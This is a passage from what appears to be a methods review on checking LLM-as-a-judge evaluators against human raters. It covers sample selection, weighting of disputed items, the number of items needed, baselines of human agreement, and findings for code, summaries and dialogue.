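The items used to check a judge against people should come from the task the judge will do. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines for using model judges, warns against assuming that a judge validated in one setting will work in another. It recommends testing the judge on both a random sample and cases chosen to be hard.

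A team should report agreement on disputed and undisputed items separately, or weight each group by its share of all items. Suppose a fifth of all items are disputed, and a judge agrees with people on 60% of those and 95% of the rest. Its agreement rate across all items is 88%, but if disputed items make up half the sample, the unweighted rate is 77.5%. The experts' sample in the formula study also had extra disputed items, so its agreement rates probably understate how often the judges would be right on a random sample.

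The number of items needed to check a model against people depends on the question. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests statistically whether a mixed panel of people and a model agrees about as well as a panel of people alone, and around 100 items are often enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each annotator in turn, makes an allowance for the model being cheaper, and calls for a different statistical method when there are fewer than 30 items.

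Choosing between two judges usually takes more items. If one judge matches people and the other doesn't on 20% of items, roughly the share assumed earlier for the encyclopedia articles, it would take about 320 independent items for a 5-point gap between their agreement rates to reach two standard errors.

One human rater is not enough to check a judge, because either could be wrong when they disagree. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three proprietary judges decided whether claims were supported. They agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and with another on 80% to 90%. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the second annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied a stricter standard to overstatement. The two annotators labelled different claims, so differences between the samples may explain part of the gap. Having both label the same claims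 would have separated the effect of the annotator from that of the sample.

A mediocre agreement score can look reasonable next to the agreement between two people. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used the open Llama 3.3 70B to label how AI assistants react when a user disagrees with them. On the hardest label, whether the assistant maintained, modified, replaced or abandoned its claim, Llama had a kappa of 0.52 with an expert, while two people had a kappa of 0.54. The comparison is fair because both figures measure agreement between two individual raters.

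When both people had chosen the same label, Llama chose it only 44.9% of the time. This is surprisingly low, because a kappa of 0.52 means that Llama matched the expert on at least 52% of the full sample, which included harder items. The 100 responses that both people labelled may have been unusual. When the study merged the four labels into two, keeping the claim or dropping it, the match rose to 85.2%. Llama would therefore be usable only for the two-way choice. *Beyond correlation* (2024) had already warned that one overall correlation can hide such differences.

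Comparing a judge with people shows little when the people hardly agree. On code readability, agreement between two raters averaged an alpha of only 0.18, and the confidence intervals for most judges, even the small open Gemma 7B, included the human level. *AltRA-Test* therefore recommends always reporting human agreement next to the result. Comparison with people also cannot detect errors that the judge shares with them.

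### Summaries and dialogue

The problems with combined labels and with sorting by disagreement apply equally to summaries and dialogue, because they come from how researchers process ratings, whatever is being rated. The ranking of judges is much less likely to carry over, because the formula study had reference answers and experts who almost never disagreed, and summaries often have neither. A judge that rejects renamed labels might also reject a faithful paraphrase in a summary, but the study did not test this. In Ahn's comparison on news summaries, GPT-5 did better than six of the seven open judges, so newer proprietary judges are not generally too strict.

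Code summaries are the closest match, since people rated them for content, conciseness and fluency, much as they would a news summary. The results depended heavily on the criterion. On Java summaries, GPT-5.5's alpha with the human median was 0.52 for content and −0.01 for conciseness. A team that asks a judge about several qualities should therefore check it against human ratings on each one.

Dialogue may be even harder to judge. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had five people rate each of about 30,000 possible next turns in conversations by professional writers. They found individual model judges unreliable compared with people, and improved the correlation with human ratings by about 30% by combining several measures. In their pilot studies, people struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was better, so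 the researchers asked only whether each reply was reasonable. Win-rate tests on HH require people and judges to choose the better of two replies, so raters are likely to disagree on many of the pairs, and a human check would need several raters per pair.
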